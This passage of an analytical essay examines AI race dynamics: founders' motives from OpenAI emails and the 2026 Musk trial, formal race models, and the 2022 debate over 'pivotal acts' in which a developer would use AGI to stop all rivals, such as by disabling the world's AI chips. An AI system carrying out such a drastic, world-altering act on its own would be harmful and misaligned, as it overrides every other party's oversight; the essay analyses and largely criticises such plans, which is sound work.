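Secrecy can still be worthwhile if people use the time it gains. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended. Once everyone has replaced the vulnerable encryption, publishing the weaknesses will do much less damage, although messages already intercepted and stored may remain at risk.

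A pause in research is harder to justify on the same grounds, because it may also delay the discovery of weaknesses that defenders need to know about. Soghoian thinks that telling AI laboratories to stop such work is unwise and will not succeed. The NSA is nevertheless considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic research and limit customers' ability to use commercial AI to find weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. These rules could make American companies' restraint more dependable, but they would not bind a laboratory in another country.

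## AI companies founded out of alarm at their rivals

The unilateralist's curse gets worse as more actors become able to take a drastic step. In AI, the number of such actors has grown partly because people who distrusted one developer founded another. OpenAI began in 2015 as an alternative to Google, which owned the AI laboratory DeepMind. Former OpenAI employees worried about its direction founded Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

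In the worked example, the laboratory most likely to deploy was one that feared its rivals too much and trusted itself too much. If the same two attitudes led people to found AI companies, real developers may be more inclined towards emergency deployment than a random group of experts.

### An alternative to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong compilation of messages that became public largely through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

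This is fairly good evidence of Altman's motives, because he was writing privately, before he had a company to promote or a lawsuit to win. His argument for building AI was that somebody would build it anyway, not that it was safe. Supporters of an Allied atomic bomb had similarly argued that Germany might build one.

In June Altman proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should govern the project. They would decide how to use the technology whenever it wasn't obvious what was good for the world. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Altman also suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the project was under way.

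Musk's own fear centred on Google's co-founder Larry Page. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his testimony that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page supposedly said that would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of this insult. His account is one side of an old quarrel, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that evidence submitted before the trial also showed that he and Altman had agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook.

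In February 2016 Musk wrote that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" within two to three years might not be above 50% but was likely above 10%. Three days later he said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". DeepMind had not built such a system by 2019, but that is only weak evidence against an estimate of slightly over 10%.

More revealingly, he wrote in the same email that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This is a bad rule for emergency deployment because it biases estimates of the default risk upward. It may be a sound rule for a business, which can lose everything by being complacent but only some money by trying too hard. If each of the ten laboratories in the worked case added 10 percentage points to its estimate of the default risk as a precaution, the probability that a given laboratory would wrongly deploy would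 rise from 13% to 29%, and the probability that at least one would do so would rise from 76% to 97%.

OpenAI's launch also provoked a response from DeepMind, the rival it feared. That day, Altman told Musk he had heard DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". One commenter on the compilation argues that Musk and Page's failure to resolve their disagreement greatly intensified a race in which DeepMind had previously faced no real competition.

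### Who could be trusted with it

Some of the founders feared whoever would control a powerful AI system as much as they feared an accident. Musk objected to what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 his co-founders began to worry about him for the same reason.

OpenAI (2024) published its version of the dispute in a post titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Early in 2017 the founders realised that they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and that summer they and Musk agreed to create a for-profit company. Musk then demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the role of chief executive. The others refused, and he resigned as co-chair in February 2018. OpenAI wrote this account while defending itself against Musk in court, but the post reproduces many of the original messages.

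Commenters on the compilation quote an email in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the other founders, told Musk they shared his concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans can.) They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

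The founders had all accepted that someone safer than Google should control a dangerous technology, but they could not agree on who. Each saw the danger of another person's control more easily than that of his own.

### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's founders had worked at the company that worried them, whereas Musk and Altman were judging Google from outside. An insider's unusually low opinion of a developer is more likely than an outsider's to reflect knowledge of the company, and less likely to be a large error. However, leaving after a disagreement can make people think worse of their former colleagues.

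Tan cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing that the company has to be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. This is a stronger reason to build powerful systems than to deploy one first, because a company in second place might still influence its competitors by showing them better methods or supporting stricter laws. It could do neither after a rival's catastrophe, so the argument for leverage can become an argument for deploying first if a company thinks one is close.

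According to Tan, Musk also presented xAI as a correction. He wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" to counter the misalignment he saw in OpenAI's and Google's systems. He had earlier helped found OpenAI out of alarm at another company.

Each new company makes it more likely that somebody will wrongly take a harmful step, even if its leaders are as careful as everyone else's. The founders could reply that having only one developer is also dangerous, especially if nobody can challenge its decisions. That may be right, but the benefit of adding another company has to outweigh the extra chance of a mistake.

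### Profit, power and the trial

People may also exaggerate their alarm, even to themselves, because they want to build AI for other reasons. One commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* guesses that if Musk had not quarrelled with Page, he would have found some other plausible criticism of his competitors. The commenter thinks people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they can do it much better than anyone else. If so, they would have little interest in joining another company's project to improve it.

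Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's mission as a nonprofit. At the 2026 trial in Oakland, California, each side accused the other of wanting money or power. Musk testified that his co-founders had wanted to "get rich", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026). Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’* reported that OpenAI's lawyer, Bill Savitt, told jurors Musk cared about "Elon Musk being on top".

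Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all", according to Fortune (2026). He argued that the only way to prevent this was to keep AI away from anyone trying to make money from it. But Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that he later acknowledged xAI was itself a for-profit company. His rocket company, SpaceX, had acquired xAI by then.

On 18 May the nine jurors found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. They served only as advisers, but the judge accepted their finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury was unanimous and that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Musk announced one anyway. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*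 (2026) pointed out that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit and did not rule on his accusations, so the verdict did not settle who was right about anyone's motives.

The early emails contain more evidence about motives than the trial did, and some of it suggests that profit wasn't the main one, at least for the first employees. OpenAI initially offered each member of its founding team $175,000 a year, and raised this to $275,000 the day after the launch. One of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. Another researcher OpenAI hoped to hire was already earning $800,000 at Facebook and worried about taking a large pay cut. OpenAI's offers also included some Y Combinator stock or a bonus, but people who only wanted money had better options. Those who joined may still have wanted prestige, or to work on the most interesting problem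 they knew of. The emails don't distinguish these motives from concern for humanity, because joining OpenAI could satisfy all of them.

Later messages show more commercial thinking. In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI or someone else did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts "to get funded". Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which became public in the lawsuit. A developer might want to limit its competitors' funding for the sake of safety, but also for ordinary commercial reasons.

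A developer's motive for going first determines what could change his mind. If he is acting because he believes a rival is careless, evidence of the rival's good safety work should make him less eager. If he mainly wants to be in control, he will probably find fault with the evidence or give a different reason for going first. He would then be closer to the free driver in the geoengineering game, whose decision did not depend on a mistake.

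### Were the founders more alarmed than other people?

In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement, which Tan quotes, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google that year and warned of the danger, also signed. General alarm about AI therefore does not distinguish OpenAI's founders from Hassabis, whose laboratory they had set out to beat, or from Hinton.

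Alarm about AI is also common outside the industry, but very few of the people who feel it have founded an AI company. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, cites a survey in which 53% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would "destroy humanity" someday. The experts whose 2026 estimates of catastrophic harm averaged 21.5% were also concerned.

Another commenter on the OpenAI emails objects to the idea on principle, arguing that people should accept that AI will come but should not hasten it. The commenter thinks the founders rejected this rule, joined the race to try to steer it, and made things much worse. People who follow the rule will not build a frontier system however high they estimate the danger to be, so the most pessimistic people may be largely absent from the group able to deploy one.

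Surveys of overall risk also measure the wrong quantity, because they don't show how much people think the risk depends on who builds the system. Suppose two people each put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20%. One thinks the risk would be the same whoever built the system. The other thinks it would be 30% if a rival built it and 10% if she did, and that each is equally likely to build it first. They would give the same answer in a survey, but only the second has a safety reason to found a company. To test whether founders were unusual in this respect, a survey would have to ask for both probabilities, preferably before any of the respondents had founded a company. A founder's later answers are less useful because running a company gives her new reasons to believe that it is safer than its competitors.

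Founders also need money and connections that few people have. Musk proposed announcing a $1 billion funding commitment so that OpenAI would not sound "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. He gave $38 million, according to OPB. He also had valuable connections, and testified that he was the only person at OpenAI who could call Microsoft's chief executive and get an answer. A lack of wealth, connections or ambition probably kept far more people from founding such companies than a lack of alarm did.

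The evidence therefore fits a narrow claim, that among people with the means to build frontier AI, those who distrusted existing developers and trusted themselves had an additional reason to enter the field. It does not show the broader claim that AI companies selected the people most afraid of AI. Tan has worked out what this combination of distrust in others and trust in themselves might lead such people to do.

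### Why the catastrophe drops out

In Tan's race between two developers, whoever deploys AGI first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of a working system, and S is the share of it that goes to the follower. The system is safe with probability π. If it is not, there is a catastrophe and each developer loses D. The leader also pays the deployment cost I.

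The catastrophe appears in both payoffs because it harms the follower just as much as the leader. When a developer subtracts one payoff from the other to decide whether it would rather lead or follow, the two terms cancel. If the winner takes everything, so that S is zero, it prefers to lead whenever V is above

I/π

Tan calls this the preemption threshold. It does not depend on D, the harm a catastrophe would do, so a developer is equally eager to go first whether a catastrophe would destroy the world or do no harm.

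The developer could instead ask whether deploying is worthwhile in itself. The leader's payoff is above zero only if V is higher than the survival threshold:

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

The survival threshold rises with D. Suppose I is 1, π is 0.6 and D is 5. The preemption threshold is then 1.67 and the survival threshold is 5. If V is 3, a developer can expect to lose 1.2 if it deploys and 2 if its rival deploys instead, so it deploys, although both developers would be better off if neither did.

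Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Its width is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, or (1 − π)D/π if the winner takes everything. Tan subtracts in the opposite order, which would give a negative number that falls as D rises, but his conclusion that the region widens with D is correct.

The result depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy either way. Tan points out that in a nuclear standoff, a country that holds back can expect peace to continue, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has not to strike first. In his model, if a developer waits, its rival will deploy. Altman made the same assumption in 2015 when he decided that AI almost certainly couldn't be stopped.

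The preemption threshold also depends on how much the follower loses by coming second. If the follower received a quarter of the value, the threshold in the example would double to 3.33, and if the two shared the value equally, neither would have reason to hurry. OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that the winner takes everything, since it started well behind Google and by 2024 was calling itself the leading AI laboratory. *Against racing to AGI* likewise argues that the winner of the race would not obviously gain a decisive advantage. Tan, however, assumes that AGI will differ from earlier products in this respect, because it could speed up progress in every field, including weapons.

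### The saviour premium in numbers

The catastrophe comes back into the decision if a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. With S at zero, the leader's payoff minus the follower's is then

π_self × V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The last term is the saviour premium. It lowers the preemption threshold to

(I − D(π_self − π_rival))/π_self

Suppose again that the cost of deployment is 1 and that the developer gives its own system a 0.6 chance of being safe. The table shows what happens if it gives its rival's system the same chance or a 0.5 chance.

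| Cost of a catastrophe (D) | Preemption threshold, rival equally safe | Preemption threshold, rival at 0.5 | Survival threshold | Width of suicide region, rival at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 0 | 8.33 | 8.33 |

At a D of 10, the premium equals the cost of deployment, so the developer would be willing to deploy a system worth nothing to prevent its rival from deploying a slightly more dangerous one. A difference in risk of ten percentage points is enough to produce this result, even though the developer believes its own system has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe.

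The premium can also be negative. If a developer rates its own system at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.6, its preemption threshold rises from 2 to 4 as D rises from 0 to 10, so greater danger makes it more willing to let its rival go first.

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race and might speed it up, because each developer would raise its estimate of D while still believing itself to be safer. But developers could also learn from an accident that they understand their own systems less well than they thought. If D doubled from 5 to 10 but the perceived difference in safety halved from ten points to five, the premium would stay the same.

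OpenAI's founders also feared that a rival might become a dictator. This fear fits the model less well, because a catastrophe harms both developers equally, while a dictatorship harms whoever is not the dictator. The model can include this harm as an extra loss K, which the follower suffers if the leader's system works. When the two systems are equally safe, K lowers the preemption threshold from I/π to I/π − K. In the example, a K of 1 lowers it from 1.67 to 0.67. Two developers who agreed completely about safety could therefore still have a strong reason to hurry if neither wanted the other to be in charge.

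Tan groups Amodei, Musk and Altman as people who justify going faster because they believe they are safer than their rivals. He cites Altman as saying that American, democratic AGI is the only protection against authoritarian AGI. That argument is about who will hold power, so K describes it better than the saviour premium does.

### Where the model departs from the curse

Tan presents the saviour premium as a formal version of the curse, but his model includes neither errors of judgement nor selection among many developers. He notes only that the harm from a catastrophe would cancel out in the same way with more than two developers.

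The premium and the curse can work together. Suppose that every developer's system has a 60% chance of being safe, and that each developer knows this about its own system but has to guess about the others. The guesses are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If D is 5, a developer that guessed correctly would have a threshold of 1.67. With two developers, the one with the lower opinion of its rivals underrates them by 5.6 points on average, which lowers its threshold to 1.20. With ten developers, the most distrustful underrates the rest by 15.4 points on average, which lowers its threshold to 0.38.

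In that case the entire saviour premium comes from error. The most distrustful developer could discover this by asking why nine others with similar evidence trusted one another more than it trusted them, but it might decide that they were careless.

Companies do differ in safety, so some must be right to think they are safer than others. But if two companies each believe their own system is ten points safer than the other's, at least one is wrong. The saviour premium still gives both a reason to deploy first.

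### When a shared risk supports restraint

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a different model. Two countries choose at the same time between a careful pace and an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance of being first is x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

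Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| | Other country is careful | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 4 − c |
| Accelerate | 8 − c | 6 − c |

If the other country accelerates, the cost c is already certain, so accelerating too gains 2. If the other country is careful, accelerating gains 2 but also brings about the cost. When c is below 2, acceleration is better in both cases, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. When c is above 2, a country that expects the other to be careful should be careful too. In general, Abraham and colleagues find that mutual restraint is stable if

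c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Mutual acceleration remains stable as well, however large c is, because a country that slows down alone cannot remove a risk that the other is still creating. The countries have to coordinate, and each needs some confidence in the other. If t is the probability that the other country will be careful, restraint is the better choice when

t × c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

In the example, a country needs to be at least 67% confident if c is 3, but only 10% confident if c is 20. A greater shared danger therefore lets countries cooperate with much less trust. But if t is zero, c has no effect on the decision, however large it is. This is essentially the situation Tan describes. He says the two models differ because Abraham and colleagues consider choices made before a race begins, while he considers a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default.

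As in the worked case, pessimism about rivals is more dangerous than pessimism about AI because it lowers t, whereas pessimism about AI raises c. Altman's first email to Musk set t close to zero, and Musk's habit of overestimating competitors would also have lowered it.

Overconfidence about winning can also undermine an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two states that can either cooperate or break away and race. It assumes that uncoordinated racing has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and caps the value of winning at 1.5. Cooperation is then stable unless one side thinks it has about a 74% chance of winning by breaking away. A typical competitor is unlikely to be that confident, but people who entered the field because they believed they could do better than everyone else might be.

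In a longer version of their game, Abraham and colleagues let AGI arrive unpredictably in any round, while both countries benefit from ordinary AI progress until then. Restraint is easier to sustain if a careful pace brings greater benefits during those rounds and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next one. A developer that thinks its rival is about to succeed will give little weight to these interim benefits, even if it is wrong about the rival.

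This model, like Tan's, leaves out the curse because both countries have the same information and agree about the risk. If they disagreed, the less worried one could break the agreement. A country that estimated c at 1 when its true value was 3 would accelerate regardless of what it expected the other to do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation, but only actors who believe in those risks would have that reason to hold back.

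Restraint is also harder when there are more developers. Suppose c is 3, accelerating still gains 2, and one developer accelerating is enough to create the danger. A developer with one rival that is 80% likely to be careful should be careful too. With three such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them will be careful is only 51%, and the developer should accelerate. Each company founded out of distrust of the existing ones therefore gives every other developer one more rival that might accelerate.

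## The 2022 dispute over pivotal acts

In Tan's model, if a developer waits, its rival deploys instead. In 2022 several AI safety researchers argued about what the first developer of AGI should do if it expects a rival to do this. One answer was to carry out a pivotal act, using its system to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. This would be the most drastic kind of emergency deployment, because it would take the decision away from every other developer.

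### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known proponent of this view was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. By 2022 he thought catastrophe was almost certain. On 1 April that year, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, he published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), he wrote in the post that it was obvious humanity would not solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI pursue the goals people intend.

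Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that while only one or a few developers have AGI, they must use it for something large enough to prevent others from building an unsafe version. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, because powerful chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. If all the leading developers held back, weaker ones would eventually catch up. Building a system too weak to be dangerous would not help, since somebody else would later build a stronger one.

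He also argued that no modest, safe version of such an act exists, because an AI system powerful enough to stop every other developer could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. His usual example was disabling the world's AI chips. He said he did not advocate this and used it only to convey how powerful the system would have to be. Developers would also have to succeed on the first attempt, because a failure might leave nobody to learn from it.

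If catastrophe is almost certain, even a very dangerous remedy can be worthwhile. Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. An act with a 49% risk of catastrophe roughly halves the danger if the default risk is 99%, but greatly increases it if the default risk is 30%.

But Yudkowsky did not think any developer was ready to act. Most of *AGI Ruin* explains why he believed nobody knew how to make such a system safe. In the terms of the ten-laboratory case, he put both the default risk and the risk of acting close to 100%, so he saw no reason to deploy. A developer could accept his view of the default risk but trust its own engineers to build a safer system than he thought possible. If it put the default risk at 95% and the risk of its own system at 40%, it would see a large benefit in acting.

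### Critch's reply

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had heard the argument from dozens of people. He answered it in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), which appeared before *AGI Ruin*, and reconstructed it in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless developers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build unsafe AGI and cause extinction.
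3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to develop the means to destroy other developers' hardware.

Critch accepted the premises but would have changed "the group allows" to "the world allows", which leaves room for someone else to stop the other projects. He argued that a company approaching AGI will probably develop other surprising abilities first and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. The outsiders can then help regulate the technology. Critch wanted humanity to have some emergency means of shutting down out-of-control AI, but he did not want AGI developers to prepare it.

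He also argued that intending a pivotal act does harm even if the act never takes place. Rivals that learn of the plan will fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and will take more risks to reach AGI first. A company planning such an act will have to hire people who are willing to attack outsiders, and who may struggle to cooperate with other institutions or, as the company grows, with one another. Once they have a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch added that a chief executive would have to wonder whether such employees might turn an AGI on the company.

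Planning a pivotal act could raise the risk of catastrophe by more than the act is expected to lower it. Suppose a laboratory has a 5% chance of ever being able to carry out its plan, and that doing so would lower the probability of catastrophe by 40 percentage points. The plan then lowers the risk by 2 points on average. If the fear and racing it provokes raise the risk by 3 points, the laboratory should not adopt the plan, even if the act itself would be a good idea.

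This objection is much weaker if catastrophe is nearly certain anyway. When the default risk is 99%, fear and racing can add at most 1 percentage point to it, so a plan that lowers the risk by 2 points is still worthwhile, whereas at a default risk of 50% they can add up to 50 points. People who disagree about the default risk may therefore disagree about whether to plan a pivotal act, even if they agree about how rivals would react to the plan.

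### Is acting alone easier than agreement?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a comment on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that Critch had listed problems with acting alone but had not shown that they were worse than the difficulty of getting the major governments to act together. Wentworth thought that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for other people's reactions.

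His main evidence was the world's failure to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Governments already had ideas for regulating it and demonstrations of the danger. He considered it a much easier case than AI, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and there is no giant economic incentive to continue the research. If governments could not agree on this, he saw little reason to expect them to agree on AI after a demonstration of its abilities.

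Critch answered that Wentworth was still considering the act without the intentions leading up to it. He argued that a laboratory would have to spend years as an organisation planning a pivotal act before it could carry one out, and that its plans would alarm other laboratories in the meantime. Wentworth replied that he had already taken this into account and that the difference in feasibility outweighed it.

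Another commenter questioned whether acting alone was easier, arguing that every government would regard a company that had disabled other people's computers as an enemy and would rebuild what was lost. To make the act last, the company would have to resist the world's armies and perhaps govern. Wentworth replied that a pivotal act need not anger governments and that military strength was not strictly necessary. That may be true of some acts, but the acts governments would tolerate may also be the ones they could most easily be persuaded to join.

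Wentworth's comparison also leaves out the unilateralist's curse. A laboratory that needs nobody's agreement can act even when its judgement is wrong, so an estimate of how often it would succeed in stopping its rivals is a poor guide to how often the world would be better off.

In June, Critch proposed aiming for the same result through what he called a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each carry out part of the change. He conceded that this would be very difficult to coordinate, but he thought it safer, because the world would not change all at once, and more practical, because it would cause less alarm. Yudkowsky replied in a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that the proposal seemed less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor the world's computers and what would happen to countries that refused. These are fair questions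 about any plan to stop all dangerous AI development, however many institutions take part.

### Scott Alexander's question

The blogger Scott Alexander, commenting on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, took a position between the two. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was probably unwise, but suggested that a well-meaning team that happened to be able to carry one out perhaps should. Such a team would have learned that existing regulation had not stopped it from getting that far and that other teams were probably close behind.

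Alexander worried that a team might act without being sure its AI was aligned, but he thought this was an ordinary cost-benefit question. The team would compare the risk from its own AI if it acted now with the risk that someone else would build a dangerous one if it waited. He asked whether there was any reason to think teams would be "systematically biased" in this calculation.

The result can be biased even if none of the laboratories is. In the ten-laboratory case, each laboratory makes the comparison Alexander describes, and its errors are as likely to favour waiting as acting. Over many such cases, the ten estimates taken together show no bias, but the highest estimate in each case overrates deployment by 28 points on average.

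Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can correct for this if the team also considers how many others could have acted and why they did not, but Alexander's version leaves that out. His proposed norm has a similar weakness, because it applies to good people and most developers believe they are good. He argued that good people would not need to race one another, since each should be equally happy for another good person to act first. That assumption can easily fail, as it did among OpenAI's founders, who agreed on their purpose but did not trust one another with control.

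Teams may also be biased towards acting, which would add to the effect of selection. This bias could come from the pressure to use a powerful system, which Critch described, and from a developer's financial and reputational stake in believing that its own system is safe.

### Does other developers' inaction count as evidence?

A developer could reply that its rivals' inaction is not evidence against acting, because they have not thought about the question or do not care about the answer. This is the strongest defence of acting alone, and it is sometimes correct. *AGI Ruin* complained that some large AI projects had leaders who openly disdained talk of AGI safety. If such a leader has never considered a pivotal act, his failure to carry one out is not evidence that doing so would be a mistake.

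Yudkowsky had defended this way of thinking in general terms in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argued against what he called modest epistemology, roughly the view that people should almost always defer to experts or to average opinion. In his account, institutions can fail to do something useful because the people in charge would gain nothing from it, because they cannot recognise who has the right information, or because no one can change a bad system alone. An outsider who finds such a reason can sometimes trust his own judgement over the institution's.

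One of his examples was the Bank of Japan, which he believed was harming the economy by creating too little money. Its officials had little to gain personally from changing course. He had sided with economists who were already making this criticism, and he took it as confirmation when Japan's growth improved after the bank changed its policy. In another example, he tried to treat his wife's winter depression by filling his home with far more bright lights than doctors usually recommend, which risked only the money he spent on bulbs.

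A pivotal act lacks these safeguards. The developer could not first try it with little at stake, might be unable to reverse a mistake, and might have no support from independent experts. The book's argument gives a developer reason to doubt that inaction reflects good judgement, but not to trust its own judgement about an untested system.

How much inaction matters depends on how likely it is that the rivals have considered the question. Suppose that deployment is equally likely to raise or lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 points, and that one of the ten laboratories estimates a benefit of 8 points. On its own evidence, there is a 73% chance that deployment is beneficial. The other nine have not deployed. Each has a probability w of having seriously judged the question, in which case it follows its own estimate, and otherwise it does nothing. If the laboratories are inattentive independently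 of one another, their inaction multiplies the odds that deployment is harmful by

((1 − 0.13w)/(1 − 0.87w))^9

A laboratory that has judged the question favours deployment with probability 0.13 when deployment is harmful and 0.87 when it is beneficial. The table also shows what happens if all nine laboratories have judged the question or none has.

| Chance that a rival has judged the question | Deployment is beneficial, rivals inattentive independently | Deployment is beneficial, all attentive or none |
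|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 72% |
| 20% | 38% | 71% |
| 50% | 3% | 68% |

If rivals overlook the question independently of one another, the laboratory should hold back when each has more than about a 14% chance of having judged it. Even if the laboratory thinks each rival probably ignored the question, it still has to take their inaction seriously, because a few of the nine have probably considered it. If all the rivals would ignore the question for the same reason, such as a shared belief that AGI is far away, the threshold rises to about 86%. The defence is therefore much stronger if the laboratory can identify a common reason why its rivals would not have considered the act.

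Whether a rival's bad motives push it toward or away from a pivotal act also matters. A company that holds back only because it fears prosecution gives little evidence about whether the act would help the world. But if the company expected to gain power or money by acting and still judged its system too dangerous, its restraint is stronger evidence than that of a company with nothing to gain.

Philosophers have studied a similar problem, peer disagreement, in which two people with the same evidence and equally good judgement reach different conclusions. David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) gives the example of friends splitting a restaurant bill. One calculates that each person owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, and that neither may dismiss the other's answer just because it conflicts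 with her own calculation, since that calculation is in dispute.

For AI, this means a developer needs a reason, independent of its own estimate of the risks, to discount its rivals' judgment. It might know that a rival has never tested whether its system could carry out such an act, or that the rival's board has forbidden discussing one. It could have recorded these facts before forming its own opinion. But if its only evidence that the others are careless is that they have not acted, it is using its own conclusion to dismiss those who disagree, which any extreme actor can do, including the one with the largest error.

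The test can be hard to apply when people disagree about many related things. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga holds that peers should give each other's opinions equal weight, but he points out that on controversial subjects people tend to see those who already share their views as peers. A developer that thinks its rivals are wrong about how AI works, how soon AGI will arrive and how governments will respond may conclude that they are not its peers, and they could conclude the same about it.

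Thomas Kelly (2005), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argued that someone who has judged the evidence correctly can be justified in keeping her opinion even when others disagree. This may be right about what the evidence supports, but it doesn't much help a developer decide whether to act, because a developer that has misjudged the evidence will also believe that it has judged correctly. Asking its rivals why they have held back would be more useful, if it could do so without revealing dangerous information. If they gave reasons it had not considered, it would have learned something important, and if they had never thought about the question, it would have better grounds for keeping its view.

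### If only one developer is capable

*AGI Ruin* allows for the possibility that only one developer has AGI when it must decide whether to act. That developer cannot learn anything from its rivals' restraint, because they are unable to act. The curse also does not arise at that moment, because the decision depends on one developer's estimate rather than the most extreme of several.

The leader may not remain alone for long, though. If five others become capable within two years, as Yudkowsky expected, six developers will have had the chance to act. If their errors are like those in the ten-laboratory case, the probability that at least one would wrongly deploy is 58%. The leader could not remove this danger by holding back, which is one reason for the leader to act first. But its estimate of the danger could also be wrong.

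A lone developer can also raise its risk of deploying wrongly by reassessing the question repeatedly. If it made five assessments, with new and independent errors each time, and deployed whenever one came out in favour, it would wrongly deploy 51% of the time instead of 13%, the same rate as five laboratories each deciding once. In practice it would probably repeat many of its earlier errors, so the risk would grow more slowly. It could reduce the risk further by counting its earlier decisions to wait as evidence against deploying.

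Selection may also have happened before anyone had AGI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that the founders of AI companies "have been selected to be blind to difficulties", because people who could be talked out of their optimism would not be running such companies. If he is right, even the only capable developer may underestimate the risk of its own system. As in the ten-laboratory case, though, general optimism about AI would partly cancel out, because it would also lower the developer's estimate of the default risk.

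Finally, a lone developer could still ask others who cannot act themselves, such as outside researchers, other companies or governments, to judge its evidence. Yudkowsky's argument for acting while there are few capable developers explains why time might be short, but it does not show that there would be no time to ask anyone.

### From pivotal acts to an international halt

In 2023, MIRI changed its strategy and made an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans its main policy aim. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), such an agreement was so obviously difficult that until recently MIRI had placed much more hope in using aligned AI to deal with the spread of AGI. It changed course because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time, and because the public and policymakers had responded to its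 warnings better than expected. It still thought policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

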